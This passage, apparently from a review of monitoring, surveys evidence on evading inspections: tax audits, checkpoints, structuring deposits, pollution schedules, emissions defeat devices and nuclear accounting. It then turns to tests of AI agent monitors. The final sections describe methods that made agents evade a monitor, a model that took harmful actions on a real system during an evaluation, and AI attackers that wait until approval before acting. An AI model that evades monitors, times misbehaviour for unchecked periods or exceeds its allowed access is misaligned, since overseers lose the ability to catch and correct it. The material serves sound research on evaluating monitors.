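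Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. In their simulations, players whose decisions are about half experience and half random noise produce rates close to the observed ones. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because they chose the amount of noise to match the data and acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise. People who disliked stealing or taking risks might also have responded less than the payoffs suggest.

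The experiment may also have been too short for players to reach an equilibrium. Simulated players without noise match the predicted rates on average, but over 1,000 rounds and with large swings. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) analyzed what appears to be the same experiment and found that people learn only slowly in such games.

A later experiment with 200 people varied the monitors' incentives instead of the penalty. In theory, this should change the theft rate but not the inspection rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, found that stronger incentives for monitors reduced theft but also led to more inspections. People seem to respond to their own payoffs as well as to the other side's. This is fairly good news for designers of monitoring systems, because cheaper or better rewarded inspections reduce violations both in theory and in the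 laboratory.

### Guessing how closely the monitor is watching

In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), potential thieves had to guess how likely they were to be caught, whereas the thieves in Leipzig could learn from experience how often monitors inspected. The 675 participants played a game once, in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. A player caught taking the points lost them and paid a sanction of between 100 and 1,900 points. This player knew the sanction but not the detection probability.

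At the lowest sanction, taking the money was profitable on average at every available detection probability. At the highest sanction, it was profitable on average only if the probability was below 44%, so the guess about that probability mattered a great deal.

Monitors chose higher detection probabilities when the sanction was higher, whether they or another player had set it. The inspection game predicts the opposite. But these monitors earned nothing for catching anyone, so a selfish monitor would always have picked the cheapest option. Those who paid for more presumably cared about the charity or felt responsible for protecting it.

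The players who could take the money didn't anticipate any of this. Their average guess about the detection probability was nearly the same at every sanction. An organization that watches more closely when it raises its penalties has to tell people so, because it shouldn't expect them to infer it from the penalties.

### Audits of tax returns and road projects

Tax experiments give people more freedom, because they can choose how much to evade. *Tax policy levers and taxpayer decision-making* (Fedeli, Bloise and Costarelli, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided over 45 rounds what share of their income to declare. Higher penalties made people more likely to declare all of it, and higher taxes made them less likely to. In the underlying model, an audit covers only the current round's income. People could therefore evade a little in every round without evidence building up against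 them, so the experiment doesn't test a monitor that adds up its signals.

Compliance also fell in the round after an audit. Economists call this the "bomb-crater effect", after the belief that a second shell won't land in the same crater. Fedeli and colleagues didn't ask people what they believed, so they can't tell whether people complied less because they thought another audit was unlikely or for some other reason. If people do think another audit is unlikely, a monitor could exploit this by sometimes auditing the same person twice in a row.

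Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, found a different response to audits in an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. People who had been audited then reported substantially more of the income that they declare themselves. The letters also increased reporting of this income, especially when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

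The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A Danish taxpayer files once a year and may know little about the chance of an audit, so they learn more from an audit than a laboratory subject who has already seen many rounds. The Danish letters are also more direct evidence for the models, because they changed only the stated detection probability.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* also puts the experiment's evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties, such as employers, report to the authority, and at 37% for income that people report themselves. Third parties report 95% of all income. If the two rates apply to these shares, the self-reported 5% accounts for almost nine tenths of the evasion. Taxpayers couldn't choose when to file, but they could choose which income to hide, and they mostly hid income that the authority couldn't easily check.

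*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested a much larger change in the audit probability in Indonesia. The experiment covered over 600 village road projects, located in East and Central Java according to the research network J-PAL. Increasing government audits from 4% of projects to 100% reduced missing expenditures by eight percentage points. Olken measured missing expenditures as the gap between a road's official cost and independent engineers' estimate of its cost, so the result doesn't depend on what the auditors found.

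The eight-point reduction is valuable, but it required almost the largest possible increase in the audit probability. Officials could choose how much to take from a project and how to hide it, but waiting for an unaudited period wouldn't have helped them, because the audit covered the whole project.

Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing expenditures in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor when they expect the government to do it. The audits may also have already prevented the thefts that villagers would otherwise have stopped. Under either explanation, a second monitor prevents less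 theft than it would alone.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

None of these experiments compares a predictable schedule with an unpredictable one. A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan did so for drunk driving. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with the state police in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 223 police stations at random to one of three groups:

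- **Fixed:** 75 stations held every checkpoint at the best location.
- **Rotating:** 72 stations moved their checkpoints among all three locations.
- **Control:** 76 stations held no checkpoints as part of the trial.

Each station with checkpoints was also randomly assigned to hold one, two or three a week, from 7 to 10 in the evening. The campaigns lasted one to three months. A driver caught drunk typically had to pay a fine of about $50 and lost the use of the vehicle, at least briefly. Such checks were new to most drivers. In the control areas, surveyors saw one on only seven of 925 nights.

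Drivers could respond by staying sober, taking another road or driving at another time. The trial therefore tests whether drivers change where and when they drive, but not whether they change pace by splitting a violation into smaller ones. The next table shows the changes in the whole area around each station, during the campaign and for 90 days afterwards.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
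|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed | −8% (not significant) | −22% (not significant) |

The abstract attributes the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints, but in the body of the paper these are averages for both kinds of checkpoint. For rotating checkpoints alone, the reduction in accidents is about twice as large, or roughly one fewer night accident per station every three months.

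There is strong evidence that rotating checkpoints reduce accidents more than fixed ones do (*p* = 0.013 for the difference), but only weak evidence that they reduce deaths more (*p* = 0.49). The fall in deaths at stations with rotating checkpoints is itself not significant at the 5% level. Fixed checkpoints may well have saved some lives too.

Fixed checkpoints took place, as far as possible, at the best location and on the best day of the week, while rotating ones took place on random days. The trial shows that the unpredictable schedule as a whole did better, but it can't separate the effect of changing the place from that of changing the day.

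Banerjee et al. registered the trial reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017) almost six years after the fieldwork, so the registration can't show which outcomes and periods they had planned to analyze. The registry entry gives the period after the campaign as six weeks, while the 2024 version gives it as 90 days. Both report the same overall reductions, which is somewhat reassuring.

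### How the drivers learned

The number of drunk drivers caught shows how people adapted. At fixed checkpoints, the number caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of checking, compared with an average of 1.3 caught per night across all stations. It also fell when fixed checkpoints were held more often. At rotating checkpoints, the number hardly fell over time, and holding them more often didn't reduce it. Many drivers had probably changed roads to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The accident figures don't support the conclusion that fixed checkpoints were steadily eliminating drunk driving, which a police chief might have drawn from the number caught alone.

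Some of the drivers who avoided the main road were sober. With two checkpoints a week, the estimates imply that roughly a quarter to a third fewer cars and motorcycles used it, although only 2% or 3% of drivers were drunk. The sober drivers may have lacked a license or wanted to avoid the delay. Their avoidance also makes the accident figures harder to interpret, because the police records don't show whether alcohol was involved, and part of the reduction in accidents may have come from lighter traffic at night.

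After the campaign, the police held a final checkpoint at the second-best location in each area, including the control areas. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at rotating stations than at control stations. At fixed stations, where the police had never checked that location, they caught 32% fewer. The 32% estimate is imprecise, and only 109 stations held the final check, but it suggests that fixed checkpoints didn't simply push drunk drivers to the second-best location.

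To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit model, named after the problem of a gambler who can learn the odds of each slot machine only by playing it. Drivers in the model choose between three roads and staying at home, and learn how often the police check a road only by driving on it. After meeting a checkpoint, a driver knows that a campaign is under way but not how long it will last or which other roads it covers.

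The researchers estimated that drivers initially saw a 21% chance of a campaign ending on any given night. While a campaign was under way, drivers saw a 15% chance of a checkpoint on the main road, 12% on the second road and 6% on the third. A driver who met the police on the main road would therefore still be wary of the second road. The third seemed safer and worth trying, and a driver who found no police there could keep using it. Rotating checkpoints removed this option.

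These beliefs also explain why the effect outlasts the campaign. The night after meeting a checkpoint, a driver puts the probability that the campaign is still running at 79%. If the driver stays at home, this probability falls by about a fifth every night, to below 10% after ten nights. But the estimated cost of meeting the police is so high that even a small risk deters drivers. If we ignore what a driver could learn by trying the second road, the estimates imply that the road remains unattractive until the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000, which takes between five and six weeks. The estimated cost is very uncertain, but halving it would shorten this period by only about three nights.

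### The best campaign for drivers who know more

With the estimated model, Banerjee and colleagues calculated how the police should use 20 checkpoints over a period of up to 120 days. The best plan depends on what drivers already believe.

| Drivers' beliefs | Police announce the start | Best length | Share on main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in the trial | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
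| As estimated in the trial | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | More than 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

Drivers in Rajasthan expected short campaigns and few checks on the smaller roads, so the police had to prove them wrong by spreading checkpoints widely over a long period. Drivers who already know the police's habits need only a signal that a campaign has begun, and the main road is the fastest place to give it. The police still have to put some checkpoints on the other roads, or drivers would switch to them. Announcing the start of a campaign helps with both kinds of drivers, as the models with commitment predict.

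These figures come from simulations, and no police force has tested the short campaign in a trial. Banerjee and colleagues fitted the model to the same experiment they use to judge it. The calculation also assumes that the police hold every planned checkpoint, but surveyors found that they held only 63%. Allowing for missed checkpoints lengthens the best campaign for well-informed drivers from 20 days to 43.

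The random assignment establishes how the checkpoints affected ordinary drivers in these areas, but it provides much less evidence about an attacker who studies the monitor for months. Drivers learned about the checkpoints mainly by encountering the police, and the researchers found no sharp drop in accidents on the following nights that would suggest news was spreading quickly. Even the well-informed drivers in the simulation know only how often the police check each road, not when.

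The model also leaves out drivers who scout the roads while sober, because Banerjee and colleagues assume that scouting isn't worth the trouble for a driver. It could easily be worthwhile for an attacker with a lot to gain. The researchers drew each station's rotation in advance, so someone who obtained the list could have avoided every checkpoint.

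## How people, firms and plants behave under real monitoring

Researchers can rarely assign real monitoring at random, but many monitors use a published threshold or timetable. If people adjust to it, their behavior should change abruptly at the threshold or on the scheduled day and vary smoothly elsewhere. Economists have found such breaks in financial transactions, company accounts and satellite data. These breaks show avoidance even when nobody gets caught.

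### Cash deposits under $10,000

Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. By the mid-1980s, criminals were avoiding these reports by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, and Congress banned the practice in 1986 (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, *Searching for Smurfs*, 2023). Splitting, also called structuring or smurfing, is a way of spreading activity over time to evade a monitor that judges each deposit separately.

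The regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* bans structuring, which covers cash transactions of any amount, over any number of days or banks, if their purpose is to avoid a report. The reporting threshold itself stays the same. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, a ruling from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, tells banks to report large enough patterns of these transactions as suspicious, even if every deposit is under $10,000.

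Before 1986, someone with $30,000 in cash could make four deposits of $7,500, avoid a report and run little legal risk. Those four deposits can now lead to up to five years in prison and the loss of the money, while a single deposit of $30,000 is legal and leads to a routine report. Anyone with an innocent explanation for the cash is better off making the single deposit.

Splitting a sum into smaller transactions also leaves a pattern. Jensen and colleagues argue that every extra transaction adds cost and risk, so a launderer who knows the threshold will stay just below it. FinCEN describes a customer who opened accounts at several banks in one county within two and a half weeks and deposited more than $540,000 in amounts of $9,000 to $9,900, which takes at least 55 deposits. The customer claimed not to know about the rule but had discussed it with a teller before the smaller deposits began.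 A jury convicted the customer on nearly 60 charges. Lincoln Daily News reported that the Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases with 1,126 defendants from 2009 to 2014.

Many people who split deposits obtained the money legally. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax authority, examined a sample of investigations. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where the auditors could determine its source, according to the Institute for Justice's *Treasury Inspector General* (2017), published by a group that litigated against such seizures. The tax authority replied that the ban on splitting deposits applies to legal and illegal money alike, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. However,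 it had already stopped seizing money solely because someone with a legal income had split deposits.

These cases are correct detections if the aim of monitoring is to enforce the ban, but mostly false alarms if the aim is to find the crimes behind the cash. The 91% figure covers only cases that investigators chose to pursue, and they may have chosen easy ones.

Launderers can also mix criminal cash with the takings of a business. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) finds that banks reported more structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020, and concludes that criminals had probably been using those businesses. This is plausible, but the reports record only what banks suspected, and honest customers' cash habits also changed in the pandemic.

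### A public threshold and a secret one

Two studies measured transaction sizes directly. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, used cryptocurrency trades from 22 exchanges over two months in 2020. Some countries required exchanges to check the identity of customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros (100,000 yen in Japan), some required checks on everyone, and others required none. To look for an excess of trades just below the threshold, which economists call "bunching", Nershi fitted a smooth curve to the number of trades of each size outside that range and compared the curve with the actual number in the range.

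Where the threshold applied, Nershi found bunching in five of the six combinations of cryptocurrency and ordinary currency, but found none below 1,000 where exchanges checked everyone or no one. The estimates seem to mean about 20% to 80% more trades than expected. Nershi describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number, but the paper's formula divides the excess over a 100-dollar range by the expected number in a single 10-dollar step.

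After the British Virgin Islands introduced the $1,000 threshold during the study, the share of bitcoin trades within $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges. There was no similar rise just below $500 or $1,500, so a general preference for round numbers probably doesn't explain the increase, although the data cover only about ten days before the threshold took effect. Nershi also found no fees that would explain the bunching. Some of these customers may have wanted privacy rather than to hide a crime.

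Jensen and colleagues looked for the same bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that keeps its alert thresholds secret. They examined about 300,000 transactions of two types and found no sign of it, and therefore no sign that the thresholds had leaked. In simulations, their method always detected splitting when it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it missed the splitting entirely in the smaller data set, where the simulation split about 50 large transactions into about 100 smaller ones.

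The two results fit the theory that secrecy makes it harder to stay just below a threshold. They don't show that secrecy stops laundering, because a launderer who has to guess the threshold may use much smaller amounts, which this method can't detect.

### Spanish firms just under €6 million

Spain's tax authority monitors firms more closely if their annual revenue is above €6 million. A special unit handles these firms, and it has more auditors per firm, who are better qualified on average. Tax rates and reporting rules are the same on both sides of the threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the 1995–2007 accounts of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

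Many more firms than expected reported revenue just under €6 million. Firms close enough to the threshold to respond reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000, or 1.6%, including those that didn't respond. Those that did respond reduced theirs by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000. This estimate is less certain because it depends on how many firms found it too costly or difficult to respond.

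The firms' reported costs suggest that they hid some of their sales rather than producing less. If firms had produced less, the more productive ones would have gathered below the threshold, and spending on both materials and wages would have risen as a share of revenue above it. Instead, the share for materials fell from almost 80% to 78% at the threshold, while the share for wages rose from 10% to 11%. This is consistent with firms below the threshold overstating their purchases and understating their wages to reduce their taxes. Some firms may also have split into several companies.

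Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also checked whether a tax break for small firms could explain the bunching. It cut the corporate tax rate by five percentage points for firms below a revenue limit, which rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period. Firms didn't bunch below that limit, so they seem to have cared more about avoiding closer monitoring than about a lower tax rate.

The response was strongest where auditors could make the most use of records. When one firm sells to another, the buyer also records the purchase, so an auditor can compare the two accounts. In industries that sold less than 10% of their output to consumers and bunched the most, such as metal manufacturing, the average reduction was €110,000 to €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. More auditors may worry retailers less because cash sales to consumers leave little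 to check, so the smaller response doesn't necessarily mean that retailers evade less tax.

The threshold stayed at €6 million while prices and revenues rose. The number of firms in the special unit more than tripled, from 11,107 to 34,923, while its staff hardly grew. A threshold fixed in money can therefore weaken monitoring over time even if nobody avoids it.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

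The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter rules and it can lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring stations measured only every sixth day, on dates the agency published before each year began. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $21,000 per station a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

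Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 stations that took readings one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when pollution had been low.

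Weather and weekly traffic are unlikely to explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn and adjusting for both barely changed the estimate. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around stations that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 stations closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days they used to monitor. Polluters had therefore mostly been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than postponing them to unmonitored ones.

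It is less certain who arranged the cuts. Cities were about 10% more likely to begin a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less, on a monitored day. Some local governments therefore probably took the monitoring schedule into account, though the difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can change their production from day to day.

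A small gap can still matter near a legal limit. If pollution on the ground follows the satellite data, a station that measures only every sixth day understates the average by about 1.3%. A county with a recorded average of 14.9 micrograms per cubic meter would then actually average about 15.1, just above the annual limit of 15 at the time.

Measuring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Zou also considers random dates, but staff need notice to prepare the filters, so the dates would have to be drawn in advance. They might not stay secret from polluters if local governments help coordinate the cuts.

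Local agencies can also stop measuring. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 monitors shut down when local governments forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

### Diesel cars that recognized the test

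Software in about 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars worldwide recognized official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, so it did not need to know the test dates. It ran the exhaust treatment fully only during the tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. In their 2014 report, two Volkswagens that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. Cars without such software can also pollute more on the road, because hills and hard acceleration strain the engine more. But a third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed near or below the limit. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in 2015.

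Unlike an attacker who behaves well only until approval, these cars could also pass every later test, so repeating the test would not have caught them. The three kinds of avoidance require different knowledge, and different measurements expose them.

| What the attacker does | Example | What it has to know | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays under a threshold | Split deposits, Spanish firms | The threshold | An excess of cases just below it |
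| Acts off schedule | Air pollution | The dates | Measurements on other dates |
| Conforms during a test | Diesel cars | What a test looks like | A test that resembles normal use |

Adding up deposits helps catch people who split them to stay under a threshold, but it wouldn't have helped in Spain, where the threshold already applies to a whole year's revenue. Random dates would make it harder to act between scheduled checks, but a car programmed to detect laboratory tests will also detect unannounced ones.

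### Eight kilograms among several tonnes

At a nuclear plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, measurements are too imprecise to rule out a slow theft, even if everyone follows the rules. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) compares this goal with what accounting could achieve at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant that was then in startup testing.

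His figures come from the physicist Marvin Miller, who calculated in 1990 the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories.

The factor of 3.29, twice 1.645, allows for a false-alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 95%. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the result is 246 kg, more than 30 times the goal. This implies that the plant processes about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a standard deviation of about 75 kg in the annual balance. The same figures give these detection probabilities for smaller losses.

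| Plutonium missing over a year | Multiple of the 8 kg goal | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

An annual balance is therefore hardly more likely to raise an alarm when 8 kg is missing than when nothing is. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reached a similar conclusion from typical inventory differences of 0.5% to 1%. He estimated that a state could take 8 kg without detection in about a month from a large plant, or over a year from a pilot plant.

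Miller calculated that weekly inventories could detect a sudden theft of 8 kg but would help less against a slow one. The smallest detectable loss over a year would still be about 34 kg if the 1% error were independent from week to week, and would remain 246 kg if the error always went in the same direction. A full inventory also takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time to run the plant.

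Both papers are about two decades old, and Lyman worked for an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists. But the main figure doesn't depend on his views, because the IAEA still expected a measurement error of 1% at such plants in 2001.

### Losses that took months or years to explain

At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. The plant started up in 1988, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder inside the equipment, but its error of about 15% meant the IAEA couldn't rule out a theft of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, and the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The cleanup and new equipment cost $100 million, and in late 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

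In 2003, Japan disclosed a cumulative difference of 206 kg at the nearby reprocessing plant after 26 years of operation. Months later, it attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these figures so precisely.

The leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, is the clearest test of the monitoring because material really was missing from where it should have been. A broken pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Nobody noticed for eight months, although the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's frequent accounting as "fully operational" in 2001. The accounting staff found the first sign of the leak, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning, but took another month to confirm the leak.

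Lyman doesn't report that anyone stole plutonium in these cases. The cases show how slowly monitors resolved large discrepancies, but they don't measure how often people steal. The leaking pipe at Thorp took eight months to detect even though nobody was hiding the losses, so a thief who did hide them could be harder to detect.

### What inspectors added to accounting

Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, proposed adding more frequent accounting by dividing a plant into areas and calculating a balance for each while the plant was running, for instance after every eight-hour shift. A thief would then have to take smaller amounts more often, and guards, cameras or the accounts could detect each theft. They tested the idea only in computer simulations. At Thorp, staff measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to calculate a full balance even once a week,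 so they estimated the daily figures partly from the density of the solution.

Inspectors can also use data that operators collect to run the plant. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, describe sensors that record the level of liquid in each tank every few seconds. A sudden loss from a tank at rest is relatively easy to detect, because comparing the readings before and after the loss cancels any constant instrument error. But these sensors do not measure plutonium directly. In 2015 inspectors had no established way to verify that the operator's data were genuine, and they did not use such data to calculate whether they met their detection goals.

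Enrichment plants, which prepare uranium for fuel, allow a different kind of check. Inspectors sample particles from surfaces near the centrifuges. Traces of highly enriched uranium can reveal forbidden production without an accurate measurement of the total. According to Miller, whose review Cochran quotes, this sampling greatly improved confidence in detecting such production after 1995. The sampling did not reveal whether a plant was making more low-enriched uranium than it declared.

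These additions make bursts harder to hide, but several depend on the operator's help. The designers of the Rokkasho system said the most important factor in its success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. The IAEA also shares a laboratory there with the operator. An operator who wanted to divert plutonium would have an incentive to cooperate less.

### What the records leave out

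Records of detected violations can't by themselves show how often slow violations succeed. Suppose 100 people violate a rule quickly and 100 slowly, and the monitor catches 90% of the fast violators and 10% of the slow ones. The records will contain 90 fast violations and 10 slow ones, so slow violations will look rare even though half the violators chose them. The same 10 slow cases could also come from 20 slow violators with a 50% chance of being caught, or from 1,000 with a 1% chance.

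Prosecutions for structuring cover only people who were caught. The studies of bunching and air pollution largely avoid this problem because they measure everyone's behavior. But they detect only avoidance that clusters around a threshold or a date. A launderer who always deposits $3,000 doesn't add to the excess of deposits just below $10,000, and a factory that pollutes slightly too much every day creates no difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

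Thorough audits of randomly chosen people, like those in Denmark, give a better estimate of how common violations are, although auditors still miss some. Planting violations, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, is a way to estimate a monitor's miss rate, but the rate may be different for an attacker who adapts.

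## Tests of AI monitors against attackers that adapt

Researchers have begun to measure how much an AI monitor's miss rate depends on the attacker. The clearest evidence comes from *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. The researchers kept the monitor and the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the attacks, and the miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%.

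### One monitor and four kinds of attack

OpenAI had previously used this monitor, which resembles the system that reviews its internal coding agents. After an agent's session ends, the monitor reads the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, and flags suspicious sessions for human review. In the tests, an agent received both an ordinary task, such as configuring a company's cloud servers, and a harmful one. Griffin and colleagues measured the miss rate as the share of completed harmful tasks that the monitor failed to flag.

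They produced the attacks in four ways: giving the agent simple instructions, refining those instructions over two rounds, training the agent further, or having another model rewrite the records of earlier attacks. They developed all the attacks against substitute monitors, without feedback from the OpenAI monitor. The table gives the highest miss rate for each method.

| Source of the attacks | Missed, cloud tasks | 95% interval | Missed, software tasks |
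|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 0.5% | 0–1.9% | 0% |
| Refined instructions | 6.4% | 2.6–11.1% | 0.2% |
| Further training | 20.8% | 12.5–29.6% | 0.7% |
| Rewritten records | 23.0% | 10.8–36.8% | 16.2% |

The lowest figure, 0.2%, came from the simpler of two sets of basic instructions. The highest figure is weaker evidence about what an agent could do, because no agent carried out the rewritten actions and a model only judged whether they would still have worked. The 20.8% from the training experiments is probably the better guide, because the agent acted in the simulated environment.

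The attacks from refined instructions and further training hardly worked on the software tasks, which they weren't developed for. But the result also depended on the monitor. When Griffin and colleagues gave the same monitoring instructions to a weaker model, one they had used to develop the attacks, it missed 36.8% of the refined-instruction attacks on software tasks, up from 0.2% with the original monitor.

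The result also depended on how much effort the team put in. The team had little success for several weeks before it found three ways to evade the monitor. If it had stopped early, it would have reported a miss rate of at most 0.5% and might have concluded that the monitor was robust.

### What a quoted miss rate means

The monitor missed 0.2% of completed attacks by one attacker and 23% of those by the most successful attacker in the study. Both miss rates are correct because, in the inspection game, the probability of detection depends on the attacker's plan. A developer who reports "a miss rate of 0.2%" has therefore reported the result for only one attacker.

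The monitor's guaranteed detection probability is its lowest against any plan available to the attacker. Tests can only put an upper limit on this probability. Here that limit is about 77%, and an untested attack method might lower it further.

An attacker who can choose a method for each task would do better than any single row of the table suggests. The next table gives the miss rates for the five harmful cloud tasks that the agent could reliably complete.

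| Harmful task | Simple instructions | Refined instructions | Further training | Rewritten records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| B | 1% | 9% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 9% | 17% | 45% |
| E | 0% | 6% | 33% | 0% |

An attacker who used the most successful method for each task would escape detection about 42% of the time, averaged over tasks. An attacker who could also choose the task would pick task A, where the miss rate is 74%. These figures are somewhat too high, because each estimate comes from only a few dozen attacks, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select ones that are high by chance. Still, an average over tasks can understate the miss rate when the attacker chooses the task.

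A miss rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, which Griffin and colleagues don't report. The monitor gives each session a severity score and flags it if the score reaches a fixed threshold, so lowering the threshold would catch more attacks. Suppose the scores of harmless sessions and attacks followed normal distributions with equal spread, and the monitor flagged one harmless session in 10,000. Bringing the miss rate against the strongest attacks from 23% back to 0.2% would then require lowering the threshold by about 2.1 standard deviations, and the monitor would flag almost 6% of harmless sessions.

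### From test attacks to real ones

Because real agents may not try as hard as these test attackers, the estimate of the monitor's performance depends mostly on how likely a determined attacker is. Suppose a misbehaving agent has a 90% chance of resembling the attacker with simple instructions and a 10% chance of resembling the one with further training. The expected miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 20.8%, or about 2.3%, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the less likely attacker.

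Griffin and colleagues use the term "legitimacy argument" for an explicit case that results on test attacks are evidence about real ones. A common argument is that the test was harder than reality, so a monitor that passed it should also work in practice. They argue that if testers make the attacks very strong and the monitor fails, developers can dismiss the result as unrealistic. With weaker attacks, though, nobody can be sure that the test was harder than reality.

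Test attacks also differ from real misbehavior in ways unrelated to strength. An agent that follows a tester's instructions may leave traces of them in its reasoning. These traces usually make the attack easier to notice, but sometimes they make it look like an honest mistake. Real incidents can also have features that no tester thought of.

In one such case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. It had been told it had no internet access, and in its reasoning it described the environment as simulated. Anthropic later ran its monitoring on the record. According to Griffin and colleagues, the monitoring flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. No published test had predicted this failure, and the usual assumption is that a monitor does better with more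 information.

### Attackers that wait for approval

The attacker in the AISI study cannot choose its pace, because the monitor judges each session only once, after it ends. Singh's experiments come closer to a game played over time. They test what happens when an evaluator approves a system and then stops checking, a case the earlier section on waiting covered in theory.

The most carefully controlled experiment used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI agents that use tools. Singh first ran 48 assessments without attacks, and all ended in approval. Singh then continued each assessment with two versions of four tasks, one with attacks and one without, in random order. The attacks caused violations in 96 of 192 tasks. Of the 192 tasks without attacks, one timed out and the other 191 had no violations.

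If the timeout counts as a violation, the attacks added 1.98 violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the attacks caused the violations. But Singh fixed the attacker's timing in advance, so the experiment measures how much harm an attacker can do after approval. It does not test whether an AI attacker would work out that it should wait.

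Another set of experiments addressed that question with the simulated robots described earlier. Some attackers followed a fixed rule, and others were AI models that chose when to act after reading the evaluation procedure. Each row of the table shows one run of about 40 tasks.

| Attacker | Harmful events after approval | Unchecked tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that refused to attack | 6 | 36 | 17% |
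| Acts at random, in about one task in six | 7 | 34 | 21% |
| Adjusts its pace towards a target rate | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| First AI model | 21 | 31 | 68% |
| Second AI model | 23 | 35 | 66% |
| Waits, can start every eighth task | 23 | 30 | 77% |
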